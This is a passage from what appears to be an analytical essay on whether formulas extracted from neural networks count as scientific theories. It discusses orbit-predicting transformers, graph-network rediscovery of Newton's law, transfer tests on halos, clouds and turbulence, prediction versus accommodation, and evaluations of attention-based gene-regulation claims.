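They also found that the units fine-tuning had changed most had become less correlated with the planet's speed and distance, but not with mass. Internò and colleagues blame the narrow fine-tuning data, in which the star always has the mass of our sun. This is a fair criticism of the experiment on our solar system, but it doesn't apply to the larger experiment behind the five formulas, where the stars' masses varied tenfold.

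Fine-tuning can also mislead in the other direction. The networks had predicted a simulated supernova poorly, and linear probes found almost no trace of the explosion's energy in them, with correlations of about 0.2 at best. Full fine-tuning raised the correlation to 0.71, presumably by teaching the network something new.

The linear probe is weaker evidence for Newton's law than the correlation of 0.91 suggests. It shows that information about the force is present, but not that the transformer uses it to predict positions, an objection that Vafa and colleagues had already made to such probes. An untrained network would be a useful comparison, because its layers also transform the positions in non-linear ways, but none of the listed comparisons uses one. And symbolic regression on the probe's output gave

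F ≈ P(r, m₂) + 1/r²

where Internò and colleagues treat P as residual noise. In Newton's law the masses multiply 1/r², whereas here it is a separate term. They acknowledge that the formula is only an approximation.

The two teams are partly measuring different things. Vafa and colleagues define a foundation model as a learning algorithm, so what fine-tuning does to the weights is part of what they want to test. Their results are good evidence that this transformer doesn't readily learn forces from a few examples, but poor evidence about what it contained before fine-tuning. The criticism by Internò and colleagues is right on the second point.

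### Ellipses or forces

Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, looked for changes that would make a transformer represent forces. They began with the transformer that Vafa and colleagues had released. It starts training with a random list of numbers for each of the 7,000 bins, so the lists for neighboring bins are initially unrelated. After training, a linear readout recovered the coordinates from these lists with an R² of only 0.86, and a circular orbit came out as four blurred clouds.

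Liu and colleagues call this a "deal breaker", since computing the force requires the distance. That seems too strong, because a transformer that predicts orbits almost perfectly must have usable information about position. Liu and colleagues grant that the transformer might store positions in a non-linear form.

They then trained transformers on simpler simulated orbits. They replaced the bins with continuous coordinates, so that nearby positions are similar inputs. They also added noise to the past positions during training, because small errors otherwise built up until the predicted planet fell into the sun or flew away. Finally, they varied how many past positions the transformer could use. Two are enough for Newton's method, as the step formula shows, but fitting an ellipse to noisy positions works better with many.

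To tell the two methods apart, Liu and colleagues fitted linear probes for the force and for the ellipse's geometry, such as its orientation and the lengths of its axes.

| Past positions available | R² for the force | R² for the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The transformer with 100 positions also predicted more accurately. A team that chose between the two models by held-out accuracy would therefore pick the one that represents the force less precisely.

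The probes show which quantities are easy to read off, but both transformers have enough information to work out both. The sun has the same mass in all these simulations, so two successive positions determine the whole ellipse, and the current position determines the force. Rearranging the step formula also gives

a ≈ (next position − 2 × current position + previous position) / Δt²

A linear probe could recover the approximate acceleration from a transformer that predicts the next position accurately and still holds the last two, even if the transformer never computes a force. This can't fully explain the probe results, because the approximation is poor when a planet swings quickly past the sun, and because the probes also recovered the force's magnitude, which isn't a linear function of its components. A stronger test would use an interchange intervention to swap in the apparent force from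 another orbit and check whether the predicted position moves as Newton's law implies.

The constant solar mass also limits the result, since these transformers could at most learn how the force depends on distance, not on the masses. Liu and colleagues add that their probes don't produce an equation and that researchers have to know in advance what to look for.

The conference version of *From Kepler to Newton* claims that such biases "do not need to know that much about the underlying law". This is fair for smooth coordinates and noise, which would suit many physical systems. But the limit of two positions, the change that shifts the transformer from ellipses to forces, comes from the form of Newton's second law.

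### How much of the law was built in

Lemos, Jeffrey and colleagues (2022), in *Rediscovering orbital mechanics with machine learning*, built in much more and got the right formula. They trained a graph network on 30 years of positions for the sun, the planets and the larger moons, 31 bodies in all, and held back another three years for validation. The positions came from NASA's Horizons service. Such services calculate positions from a gravitational model fitted to observations, so Newton's law had already helped to shape the data.

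The message for each pair of bodies depended on their displacement and on one adjustable number per body, and a body's acceleration was the sum of its messages divided by its number. Symbolic regression on the message function then tested over a hundred million formulas. The best was

F = −G M₁M₂ **r** / r³

where **r** is the displacement. This is Newton's law, with the direction of the force included. The formula combines what the network learned with what its designers supplied.

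| Part of the theory | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Forces act between pairs of bodies and add up | built in |
| The two bodies in a pair exert equal and opposite forces (Newton's third law) | built in |
| Acceleration is force divided by a fixed number for each body (Newton's second law) | built in |
| The force depends only on the displacement and the two bodies' numbers | built in |
| The law is the same in every direction | encouraged by randomly rotating the training data |
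| The force is proportional to both numbers | learned |
| The force acts along the line between the bodies and falls off as 1/r² | learned |
| The value of each body's number, which is its mass | learned |

Even the learned parts owe something to the design. The network received the logarithms of the distance and of the bodies' numbers, and it produced the logarithm of the force's magnitude. In these terms, Newton's law is

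log F = log G + log M₁ + log M₂ − 2 log r

which is a linear function, about the easiest kind for a network to learn. The designers didn't choose the −2, but they chose coordinates in which any power law is simple. Lemos and colleagues say openly that these choices helped, and that the rediscovery was only possible because they had assumed Newton's second and third laws and spherical symmetry.

A circular orbit shows how much Newton's second law contributes. A planet that takes time T to complete a circle of radius r has an acceleration of 4π²r/T². Kepler had already found that T² is proportional to r³, so the acceleration is proportional to r/r³, or 1/r². Anyone who accepts Newton's second law can therefore derive an inverse-square force from a table of distances and periods.

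Derman points out in *The Limitations of Machine Learning in Finding the Laws of Nature* that the inverse-square law alone isn't enough to predict how planets move. Newton also had to come up with the law of motion, and Derman considers it a fantasy that regression could find such laws. Lemos and colleagues supplied the law of motion themselves, so their result doesn't refute him.

Their result is still informative, since the data could have led to a different exponent and the team didn't give the network the masses. Its mass estimates were off by 9.1 per cent on average. When the team replaced the message function with the formula and fitted the masses again, the error fell to 1.6 per cent. The worst estimates were for bodies that barely pull on anything else, because a body's own mass cancels out of its acceleration.

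The formula with refitted masses predicted the orbits as well as Newton's law with the true masses, while the network's own predictions drifted away from the real orbits within months. The formula therefore describes the solar system better than it describes the network it came from.

The transformer that Vafa and colleagues trained predicted orbits almost perfectly but yielded no force law, while the less polished simulator that Lemos and colleagues trained yielded the correct one. Their errors aren't directly comparable, because the data and time steps differ, but accuracy clearly did not make the law extractable. Lemos and colleagues had given their network a part that could only act as a force. Their result supports the conclusion that *if* bodies accelerate because of pairwise forces that add up, those forces follow an inverse-square law.

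For a lone planet around a heavy sun, Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses predict the same orbit, so predicting that orbit cannot test one against the other. Their predictions differ when planets pull on one another, because a planet then departs from its ellipse. The solar-system data contain this effect, but the simulations by Vafa and colleagues leave it out.

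## Transfer to new regimes

When two accounts agree on all the data, as Newton's law and Kepler's ellipses do for a lone planet, researchers have to test whether they *transfer* to a regime that was not used to produce them. How strongly a success supports an account depends on how the new cases differ from the old ones.

| New cases | What a success counts against | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
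| Fresh samples from the same conditions | accounts that fit chance patterns in the first sample | every account that agrees with this one under those conditions |
| Conditions outside the training range | accounts that work only inside the range | associations that happen to persist in the new conditions |
| Deliberate interventions | associations without a causal effect | interventions that nobody tried |

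Testing an account on fresh samples is only a baseline, because the samples come from conditions that helped produce the account. The asthma rule shows how the rows differ. It works for new patients at the same hospitals, and probably at other hospitals that treat asthmatics the same way, but it fails once somebody uses it to send asthmatics home.

### Invariance

In *Making Things Happen* (2003), the philosopher James Woodward argues that a generalization can explain something if it is *invariant*, meaning that it continues to hold under at least some interventions on the quantities it relates. An intervention on a quantity x changes x in such a way that any resulting change in another quantity y comes through x. People can use an invariant generalization to work out what would have happened if x had been different, which Woodward takes to be the point of an explanation. Invariance comes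 in degrees, and a generalization doesn't have to hold everywhere to be explanatory. For example, a spring stretches in proportion to the load until the load is heavy enough to deform it permanently, but the relation is still explanatory for lighter loads.

Peters, Bühlmann and Meinshausen (2016) turned a similar idea into a statistical procedure in *Causal Inference by Using Invariant Prediction*. They start with data from several environments, such as different hospitals or experimental conditions, and look for a set S of inputs for which

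P(y | x_S) in environment e = P(y | x_S) in environment f, for all e and f

If S consists of the direct causes of y, this equality holds however much the environments change the inputs, as long as the environments don't act on y directly and no unmeasured factor interferes. The procedure tests every set of inputs and keeps only the inputs that appear in every set that passes. Under these assumptions, and with a probability the user chooses, such as 95 per cent, every input it keeps is a direct cause.

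A made-up river shows why this matters for transfer. Its height y depends on rainfall x₁, and the reading x₂ on a gauge depends on the height:

y = x₁ + noise
x₂ = y + gauge error

If the noise and the gauge error both have a variance of 1, the best prediction of the height is ½x₁ + ½x₂, with an average squared error of 0.5. Rainfall alone gives an error of 1. On a second river with heavier rain and a worse gauge, whose error has a variance of 4, the same two-input formula has an error of 1.25, while rainfall alone still has an error of 1. The two-input formula is less accurate there because the relation between the gauge and the height has changed.

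With enough data from both rivers, the procedure would keep rainfall and drop the gauge. But if the rivers differed only in their gauges, it would keep neither. The heights would then have the same distribution at both rivers, so even the empty set of inputs would pass, and the procedure keeps only inputs that belong to every passing set. It can therefore identify rainfall only if the distribution of heights differs between the rivers.

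### A formula that fails at ninety degrees

The textbook formula for the time a pendulum takes to swing back and forth is

T = 2π√(L/g)

where L is its length and g is the acceleration due to gravity. For a pendulum one metre long, this gives 2.006 seconds, however wide the swing. The true period depends on the width.

| Largest angle from the vertical | True period | Error of the formula |
|---|---|---|
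| 5° | 2.007 s | 0.05% too low |
| 20° | 2.021 s | 0.8% too low |
| 45° | 2.086 s | 3.8% too low |
| 90° | 2.368 s | 15.3% too low |

Gravity gives a pendulum at angle θ an angular acceleration of −(g/L) sin θ. The error comes from replacing sin θ with θ to derive the formula. At 20°, θ is 0.349 radians and its sine is 0.342, so the approximation is close. At 90°, θ is 1.571 and its sine is 1, so the approximation greatly overstates the pull towards the middle and makes the predicted period too short.

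Suppose a team trains a network on pendulum swings of up to 20° and extracts a formula that fails at 90°. The formula could still be a theory with a limited range. Denying that it is a theory at all seems too harsh, since even Newton's law of gravitation is slightly wrong about Mercury's orbit. But if the team can restrict the range after every failure, no failure can show that the formula is wrong.

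The pendulum formula's range is more respectable because physicists can calculate it without watching any wide swings. A better approximation is

T ≈ 2π√(L/g) × (1 + θ²/16)

where θ is now the largest angle, in radians. The extra term is 0.8 per cent at 20° and 15 per cent at 90°, so it shows roughly where the simpler formula stops being useful. An extracted account usually comes without such a calculation. Until someone finds the reason why it works, its range is wherever people have tested it.

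The formula also shows why interventions are a separate test. Rearranged as L = gT²/4π², it predicts a pendulum's length from its period just as accurately. But lengthening the string changes the period of a free swing, while pushing the pendulum back and forth at a different pace doesn't change the string's length. On Woodward's view, this is why the length explains the period but not the reverse.

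### Dark matter halos

Cranmer and colleagues tested transfer on a problem with no known formula. Dark matter makes up about 85 per cent of the matter in the universe, and gravity gathers it into clumps called *halos*. The team wanted to predict the *overdensity* δ at each halo from the halo itself and its neighbors:

δ = (ρ − average ρ) / average ρ

Here ρ is the density of matter, smoothed over the area around the halo. A δ of 0 means average density, and a δ of 1 means twice the average.

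The data came from a single simulated universe in its present-day state, with 215,854 halos. The team linked halos less than about 150 million light years apart and trained a graph network on their masses, positions and velocities. As with the planets, the assumption that the neighbors' influences add up came from the architecture. A training penalty favored compact messages, and 99 of the 100 numbers in each message hardly varied, so each neighbor's influence was effectively a single number.

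The team ran symbolic regression on the message function and on the function that turns the summed messages into a prediction. Together, the two results give

δᵢ ≈ C₁ + eᵢ / (C₂ + C₃Mᵢ)

eᵢ = Σⱼ (C₄ + Mⱼ) / (C₅ + (C₆rᵢⱼ)^C₇)

where Mᵢ is the halo's own mass, the sum runs over its neighbors j, and rᵢⱼ is the distance to each neighbor. The team then refitted the seven constants to the halo data. The formula's average error was 0.0882. A simpler formula that the team designed by hand, which adds up the mass within a fixed radius, had an error of 0.121, and predicting the same value for every halo gave 0.421.

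The fitted value of C₇ is about 20, so a neighbor's weight falls steeply around a certain distance. A neighbor 20 per cent closer than that distance has 99 per cent of the maximum weight, and one 20 per cent further away has 2 per cent. The formula therefore mostly adds up the mass inside a sphere. Since δ is a smoothed density, this may partly reflect how the team calculated δ. Cranmer and colleagues think the formula makes physical sense overall, but they find some of its features less clear and leave the detailed interpretation to a later study.

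For the transfer test, they withheld the densest 20 per cent of the halos, those with δ above 1. They trained a new network on the rest, repeated the extraction and got a formula of the same form. The constants, refitted to the same 80 per cent, differed from the earlier ones by no more than 5 per cent.

| | Average error on training halos | Average error on withheld halos |
|---|---|---|
| Graph network | 0.0634 | 0.142 |
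| Extracted formula | 0.0811 | 0.0892 |

The network's error more than doubled, while the formula's rose by a tenth. Cranmer and colleagues conclude that the formula generalizes much better than the network it came from.

For that very reason, the formula is not a faithful description of the network. If it matched the network's outputs on the withheld halos, it would make the same errors there. The two sets of errors even put a lower limit on the mismatch:

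average |formula − network| ≥ average |network − true δ| − average |formula − true δ|

On the withheld halos, the right-hand side is 0.142 − 0.0892, or about 0.053, so the formula and the network must differ by at least that much on average. A formula that transferred better would have to differ from the network by more.

The formula's success is therefore evidence about the simulated universe rather than about what the network had learned of dense regions. The network still helped to find the formula, since symbolic regression returned a meaningless equation that fitted poorly when Cranmer and colleagues ran it directly on raw data from simulated particles. But after refitting, only the formula's form comes from the network, and all its numbers come from the halos. It is best to treat the formula as a hypothesis that the network suggested, and to judge it as if a cosmologist had guessed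 it. The faithfulness premise is then unnecessary, because the formula is judged by its own success.

That record is promising but short. The test also put the network at an unusual disadvantage, because the team picked the withheld halos by δ, the quantity that the network had to predict. No training halo had a δ above 1, and the training minimized the average absolute error. The ideal predictor for such data outputs the median δ of the training halos with the same inputs, which can't be above 1. A network that had learned its training population perfectly would have been wrong about every withheld halo whose inputs resembled those of training halos. A formula with seven constants isn't flexible enough to follow such a cutoff closely, which makes it somewhat less accurate on the training halos but more accurate outside their range. Withholding the heaviest halos instead would have made the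 comparison fairer.

Cranmer and colleagues also compared the extracted formula only with the network on the withheld halos. Without a figure for the hand-designed formula on the same halos, it is hard to know whether the extracted formula transfers especially well or whether most short formulas would. A stronger test would apply the extracted formula, with the same constants, to a simulated universe with different cosmological parameters.

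### Clouds

Climate researchers have applied equations further from their original data. A climate model divides the atmosphere into cells that are typically 50 to 100 kilometres wide, too large to represent individual clouds. A *parameterization* is a formula that estimates such small-scale processes from the average conditions in a cell. In *Data-Driven Equation Discovery of a Cloud Cover Parameterization*, Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2023) looked for a formula for the fraction of a cell that clouds cover. They used data from simulations with a grid of about 2.5 kilometres, averaged over cells of 80 kilometres.

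The team used neural networks to choose five inputs and then ran symbolic regression on the simulation data. The resulting equation is therefore not an extracted account in the strict sense, but the question of transfer is the same. It has the form

cloud cover = I₁(humidity, temperature) + I₂(change in humidity with height) + I₃(cloud water, cloud ice)

and an R² of 0.94 on the simulation data, against 0.96 for a network with the same inputs.

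Grundner and colleagues then tested their equations and networks on ERA5, a *reanalysis*, which combines decades of weather observations with a weather model. Without retuning, all of them had an R² below 0.15. After each was retuned on a single column of air at a single moment, the equation did best, with a median squared error of 148 against 200 for the best networks. With more data from ERA5, the networks did best again.

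The equation's advantage was thus its need for very little data to adapt. This is useful, but once the constants are partly based on ERA5, success on ERA5 shows only that the equation's form transfers. Some constants changed a lot. The one that controls the humidity-change term halved, and because it is cubed, this alone shrinks the term to an eighth of its former size.

The pendulum formula also needs a new value of g on the moon, where gravity is about six times weaker, but an astronaut can measure g by dropping a stone before building any pendulum. The cloud equation's constants have no meaning outside the equation, so nobody can know their values for a new dataset before fitting the equation to that data.

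A running climate model is a harder test, because the equation's output affects the simulated weather that provides its next inputs. Grundner, Beucler and colleagues (2025), in *Reduced cloud cover errors in a hybrid AI-climate model through equation discovery*, put the equation into such a model. With the equation's original constants, the simulated radiation was far from observations. The team then retuned 24 parameters, including ten in the equation, against observations. In a 20-year simulation, the cloud cover error was 15.4 per cent lower than in the standard model tuned in the same way, and 75.8 per cent lower over the Southern Ocean.

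That is a fair comparison between two tuned models, but average global cloud cover was one of the tuning targets, so the improvement partly reflects fitting. The constants also changed differently this time. The one that had halved on ERA5 rose by about 1 per cent. This may only mean that the search started from the old value and moving away from it would have improved the fit little, but the difference makes it harder to regard the constant as a property of clouds.

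Grundner and colleagues also warmed the sea surface by four degrees everywhere in the model. Cloud tops rose and low clouds became rarer across much of the globe, as other models and physical reasoning suggest they should. This agreement makes the equation more plausible in a warmer climate but does not confirm it, because the intervention was on a simulated planet and nobody has the true answer to compare the result with.

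### Turbulence

A *closure*, the equivalent of a parameterization for turbulent flow, estimates how eddies too small for the grid affect the larger flow. In *Learning Closed-form Equations for Subgrid-scale Closures from High-fidelity Data*, Jakhar, Guan and colleagues (2023) searched for closures using sparse regression, which picks a few terms from a large library. They used high-resolution simulations of two-dimensional turbulence and of convection in a fluid heated from below. As with the cloud equation, they took the formula directly from simulation data.

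The closures appeared to transfer very well, but simulations that used them were unstable. The closures had the same form in both systems, and within each system their coefficients stayed the same when the team changed the properties of the flow. The predicted effects of the small eddies usually had a correlation above 0.95 with the true ones. However, in two dimensions the closure transfers no kinetic energy between the large and small scales, so it leaves out one of the main things that small eddies do. The high correlation didn't rule this out because it measures the pattern of the forces, which can be nearly right while the energy transfer is wrong.

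Jakhar and colleagues also explain why the formula held so widely. It is the first term of a series that researchers had derived by the 1970s, and it follows from averaging alone. Suppose two quantities u and v change steadily across a cell of width Δ, with slopes u′ and v′. Then

average of uv − (average of u × average of v) = u′v′Δ²/12

whatever u and v are. The factor Δ²/12 is the average squared distance from the middle of the cell. For the two most common ways of averaging, the regression on two-dimensional turbulence returned Δ² divided by roughly 11 to 12. As Jakhar and colleagues point out, nothing in the derivation is specific to turbulence, or even to physical systems.

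The closure is a correct approximation, but it transferred between fluids because it mainly describes how the researchers averaged their data. The sharp edge in the halo formula gives a weaker reason to suspect the same of that formula. An account can succeed in many regimes without describing the part of the domain that interests people.

The failure in running simulations was more informative because it showed what was missing. In 2023, the team recommended judging candidate equations by physical measures as well as by their fit to the data. Jakhar, Guan and Hassanzadeh (2025), in *An Analytical and AI-discovered Stable, Accurate, and Generalizable Subgrid-scale Closure*, report a formula for two-dimensional turbulence that keeps the simulation stable and reproduces the statistics of the finer simulation, including those of extreme events. They explain that earlier work had found only the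 second-order part of the series.

### Which differences matter

One objection applies to all these tests. Any two datasets differ in countless ways, such as the date, the place and the computer that stored them, so "new regime" has no definite meaning until someone specifies which differences matter. Doing that requires the domain knowledge that the account was supposed to provide.

How different two regimes look is a poor guide to whether an account will transfer between them. With the right value of g, the pendulum formula works on the moon, but it fails in the original room when someone pulls the pendulum out to 90°. The cloud schemes of Grundner and colleagues, trained on an 80-kilometre grid, failed on ERA5 without retuning but became more accurate on grids of 40 and 20 kilometres.

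People can't always list the relevant differences between regimes beforehand. In 1672, the astronomer Jean Richer found that a pendulum clock adjusted in Paris lost about two and a half minutes a day in Cayenne, near the equator, where gravity is slightly weaker. An account extracted from pendulums in Paris would have been T = 2.006√L, with the period T in seconds, the length L in metres, and no term for gravity. Nothing in the Paris data would have suggested that latitude mattered.

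The objection defeats the bare claim that an account "transfers", but it has less force against a specific claim, such as that the halo formula transfers from δ below 1 to δ above 1 within one simulation. Some tests also follow from the account itself. People can try input values outside the old range, and they can vary quantities that the account leaves out, since leaving them out implies that they make no difference. The pendulum formula leaves out the bob's weight and the swing's width. Changing the weight doesn't make the formula less accurate, but changing the width reveals its error.

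An account leaves out countless quantities, so researchers still have to choose which ones to test. Rival accounts help them choose, because the useful conditions are those in which the rivals make different predictions. The choice takes some knowledge of the domain, but much less than knowing the right account.

*Learning Symbolic Physics with Graph Networks* tests how message length affects a graph network's ability to handle more bodies than it was trained on. A network can encode the force between two bodies in a message, but it can also use longer messages to pass on each body's properties and leave the forces to the function that reads the sum of the messages. Both methods can work for the number of bodies in the training data, but the second may fail when another body is added. The researchers trained networks with different message lengths on four or six bodies moving in three dimensions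 and tested them on more. Errors grew sharply for networks with more than three numbers per message, and less sharply for those with two or three.

Changing the number of bodies was a good test of transfer because it could expose a specific wrong mechanism. But the networks with only two numbers per message also passed, although a force in three dimensions has three components. Passing was therefore evidence against that mechanism, but it did not show that a network had learned the whole force.

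## Successful prediction

The halo formula predicted the withheld halos without the network, but for many extracted accounts, only the network has made any predictions. For example, a team may report that its network diagnoses a disease with 95 per cent accuracy, and then list the inputs with the highest attribution scores. The 95 per cent measures the network's diagnoses, and nobody could diagnose a patient from the list alone.

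An account gets credit for a prediction only if someone can derive the prediction from the account without running the network. Vafa and colleagues' transformer predicted orbits accurately, but the five force formulas they extracted from it get no credit for those predictions. Lemos and colleagues computed orbits from their formula, so it does get credit for them.

The account also has to predict better than a simple rule that people could have used without it, known as a *baseline*. One way to express this is a skill score:

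skill = 1 − account's error / baseline's error

A skill of 0 means the account predicts no better than the baseline, and a skill of 1 means it makes no errors. On the full data, the halo formula's skill is 0.79 against a baseline that predicts the same density for every halo, but only 0.27 against the formula that Cranmer and colleagues designed by hand. The lower number is a better measure of what extraction added, because the team could already write down the simpler, hand-designed formula.

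### Prediction and accommodation

Philosophers disagree about whether it matters that a theory predicted a fact rather than *accommodated* it, meaning that someone built the theory to fit the fact. A famous example of prediction is the bright spot in the middle of a small disc's shadow. In 1818, Augustin Fresnel entered his wave theory of light for a prize of the French Academy of Sciences. Siméon Poisson, one of the judges, worked out that the theory implied such a spot, which seemed absurd. François Arago then looked for the spot and found it.

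In *Fresnel, Poisson and the White Spot* (1989), the philosopher John Worrall found that the judges gave the spot little weight in their report compared with Fresnel's success in explaining patterns of light that people had already measured. Worrall thinks the judges were right, because Fresnel had used neither kind of fact to build his theory. On this view, a prediction is *use-novel* if nobody used the predicted fact to construct the theory, regardless of when people discovered it.

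Worrall's view explains why a theory gets less support from data used to set its constants. If someone sets a theory's free constant to match a measurement, the theory would have matched almost any measured value. The match then supports that value of the constant, given the theory, but not the theory itself. Cranmer and colleagues fitted seven constants in the halo formula to a set of halos, so the formula's fit to those halos is weaker evidence for its form than its fit to the withheld halos.

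The opposing view is that only the relation between the theory and the evidence matters. In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), the economist John Maynard Keynes called the special virtue of prediction imaginary. Suppose two scientists propose the same formula and have the same 30 measurements. One wrote the formula down after 20 measurements and predicted the last ten, while the other waited for all 30. It seems odd to believe the formula more when the first scientist presents it, and Bayes' rule has no term for when someone thought of a hypothesis.

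Christopher Hitchcock and Elliott Sober take a middle position in *Prediction Versus Accommodation and the Risk of Overfitting* (2004). A scientist who adjusts a theory to all her measurements risks overfitting, and successful prediction is evidence that she avoided it. But it is only indirect evidence. If other people can see the data and the formula, they can judge the risk of overfitting for themselves, for instance with a score due to the statistician Hirotugu Akaike:

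estimated predictive accuracy = log-likelihood − number of adjustable constants

One way to score a formula is to take its log-likelihood, which measures how probable the formula makes the data, and subtract one for each constant. A formula with 12 constants then has to beat one with seven by more than 5 units of log-likelihood to score higher. A scientist who uses such a penalty properly can even do better by fitting the formula to all 30 measurements than by holding some back to test its predictions, because she has more data to fit.

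Hitchcock and Sober's argument gives a good reason to insist on use-novel predictions from extracted accounts, even if Keynes was right in principle. Akaike's score counts the constants in one formula, but Lemos and colleagues' search went through more than a hundred million formulas. A search that large can fit noise with a formula that has hardly any constants, and the right penalty is difficult to calculate. It is much easier to test the formula on data the search did not use.

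### Held-out data that helped choose the formula

A researcher may fit candidate formulas to one part of the data, score them all on held-out data and publish the best one with its held-out score. The held-out data are then no longer use-novel, because the researcher used them to select the formula.

The effect can be large. Suppose 1,000 formulas each predict whether a patient will recover, and each is right half the time by chance. If their guesses are independent, there is a 72 per cent chance that at least one gets 17 or more of 20 held-out patients right. If only this formula were published, the accuracy in the paper would be at least 85 per cent, but the formula would get about half of the next 20 patients right. Real candidates resemble one another, which makes the effect smaller, but Genkin and Engel's landscapes show that it doesn't go away.

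The usual remedy is to split the data three ways, fitting the formulas on one part, choosing among them on another and testing the winner once on the last. The test part loses its value if the team looks at the result, changes its method and tests again. Scientists can also use facts less formally to help select a theory. Albert Einstein's theory of general relativity gave the right value for a small drift in Mercury's orbit, about 43 arcseconds a century, with no constant adjusted to fit it. But an earlier version had given 18, which was one of his reasons for abandoning it.

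### Gene regulation read from attention

Biologists need accounts that predict what a drug or a mutation will do. A gene is *active* in a cell to the extent that the cell is copying it into RNA. Some genes produce proteins called transcription factors, which raise or lower the activity of other genes. A map of which genes regulate which would help researchers make these predictions.

scGPT and Geneformer are transformers trained on gene activity in roughly 30 million individual cells each. Their layers contain *attention heads*, which compute how much the network should draw on one gene when it processes another. The papers that introduced both networks present these attention weights as a way to infer regulation. A strong weight between genes A and B becomes the claim that A regulates B, and this is an extracted account that people can test without the network. If A regulates B, then suppressing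 A should often change B's activity.

In the February 2026 preprint *Systematic Evaluation of Single-Cell Foundation Model Interpretability Reveals Attention Captures Co-Expression*, Kendiukhov tested such claims in 37 analyses with 153 statistical tests. A revised, peer-reviewed version, *Systematic evaluation of single-cell foundation model interpretability*, appeared in *BMC Genomics* in July.

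The main test uses experiments in which biologists suppressed one gene at a time and measured all the others. For each suppressed gene, Kendiukhov ranked the other genes by their attention score and checked whether the genes that changed were near the top. The measure is the *AUROC* (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen gene that changed ranks above a randomly chosen gene that did not. For example, if the changed genes score 0.9 and 0.4 and the unchanged ones score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the changed gene ranks higher in five of the six pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

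The baselines were three properties of each gene in undisturbed cells: its average activity, its variance across cells, and how often the measurement fails to detect it. The table shows the results for Geneformer in K562 cells, from a leukaemia, and RPE1 cells, from the retina.

| Method of ranking | AUROC, K562 | AUROC, RPE1 |
|---|---|---|
| Attention scores | 0.704 | 0.747 |
| Plain correlation between the two genes' activity | 0.703 | 0.658 |
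| Variance alone | 0.881 | 0.866 |
| All three gene properties | 0.895 | 0.942 |
| Change from adding attention scores to the three properties | −0.0004 | +0.0001 |

In K562 cells, the single properties had AUROCs between 0.81 and 0.88. When 56 of 2,000 genes change, an AUROC of 0.70 means that about 580 unchanged genes rank above the average changed gene, and an AUROC of 0.88 means that about 230 do.

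This result is damaging because variance ranks the genes in the same order whichever gene the biologists suppress. This ranking contains no information about which genes regulate which, yet it predicts the changes much better than the supposed map of regulation. Kendiukhov explains that genes with high activity and variance are more likely to show a detectable change, whatever causes it.

In the RPE1 column, attention scores predict better than correlation but add almost nothing to the three gene properties, so their advantage over correlation probably comes from tracking those properties more closely. A comparison with correlation alone would suggest that Geneformer had learned something extra about regulation in these cells. Kendiukhov also compared each changed gene with unchanged genes of similar activity, variance and detection rate, and the AUROC for attention in RPE1 cells fell to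 0.568. Another test would remove the problem entirely by checking whether a given gene B changes more when biologists suppress its supposed regulator than when they suppress other genes, since B's own properties are the same in every such comparison.

Kendiukhov took some care over use-novelty. He chose Geneformer's layer 13 for the main comparison because it had done best on brain tissue, before he examined any of the K562 experiments. He then searched all 18 layers and picked layer 15, with an AUROC of 0.743. He used cross-validation, choosing the layer on some experiments and scoring it on others, so this figure doesn't merely reflect a lucky choice of layer. However, the advantage over correlation reversed in K562 experiments that boosted genes instead of suppressing them.

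### What the failed prediction rules out

Kendiukhov also removed the heads whose attention best matched TRRUST, a database of known pairs of transcription factors and their targets. If these heads encode the network's knowledge of regulation, removing them should lower the scores. Removing the top 50 of Geneformer's 324 heads left the AUROC almost unchanged, at 0.701, while removing 20 random heads lowered it to 0.697. Kendiukhov concludes that the supposedly regulatory heads matter less than random ones.

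This may be partly because of where he read the scores. The starting value of 0.704 is the one for layer 13, and if all the scores came from that layer, removing heads in later layers could not have affected them. Removing every head in layer 14 left the value at exactly 0.704. The heads that match TRRUST tend to be in late layers, so removing many of them may not have affected the scores, while most random heads are in earlier layers. The network's own output changed 23 times as much when he removed TRRUST-matching heads as when he removed random ones. The result therefore applies to the attention scores and doesn't show that the network predicts equally well without these heads.

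The revised version adds a test on scGPT, where removing a head can affect all later layers. Removing the 20 best-matching heads did lower the attention scores' ability to recover TRRUST pairs, by 0.04 to 0.10 depending on the tissue, but the difference from removing 20 random heads was well within random variation. This is better evidence that the information about regulation isn't concentrated in a few heads.

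Failing to predict changes doesn't show that the claimed regulatory links are false. When biologists suppress gene A, the cell may compensate, so that gene B hardly changes even though A regulates it directly. B may also change through a long chain of effects that starts at A. The attention patterns do reflect some known biology, since early layers partly match known contacts between proteins and late layers partly match TRRUST, with an AUROC of up to 0.75. The February version concluded that attention doesn't encode the causal signal people read into it, and Posner and colleagues repeat this conclusion. The July version limits the negative finding to predicting which genes change, and recommends attention scores, calculated separately for groups of similar cells, as a source of hypotheses.

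Kendiukhov also checked whether the test could detect regulation at all. He simulated cells with a known regulatory network, and adding information about pairs of genes improved the AUROC by 0.45 to 0.52. But he had rescaled the simulated genes so that their variance carried no information. The simulation therefore shows that the test detects a strong signal when the best baseline is uninformative, which is easier than detecting a weak signal alongside a strong baseline.

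### Features and attributions

In another preprint, *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) looked beyond attention by training sparse autoencoders on every layer of both networks. This produced 82,525 features from Geneformer and 24,527 from scGPT. About half of the Geneformer features and a third of the scGPT features matched at least one entry, such as cell division or DNA repair, in databases of biological knowledge.

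Kendiukhov tested whether the features also reflect regulation by giving Geneformer measurements from cells in which biologists had suppressed one of 100 genes. At least one feature responded for 92 of the genes. But of the 48 transcription factors among them, only three (about 6 per cent) produced a response in features linked to their known targets, well below the 30 per cent he had set as the mark of success. A version trained on more varied tissue raised the count to five.

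The databases supplied the labels, so a label such as "DNA repair" is not the network's prediction about cells. The transcription factor test does require something new, but it is hard to pass because TRRUST lists only some of the real targets, there were only 20 cells for each suppressed gene, and a feature for a factor's targets need not respond unless those targets changed in these cells. Kendiukhov infers that the network itself is the bottleneck. The data make this plausible but don't establish it, and he ran the test only on Geneformer.

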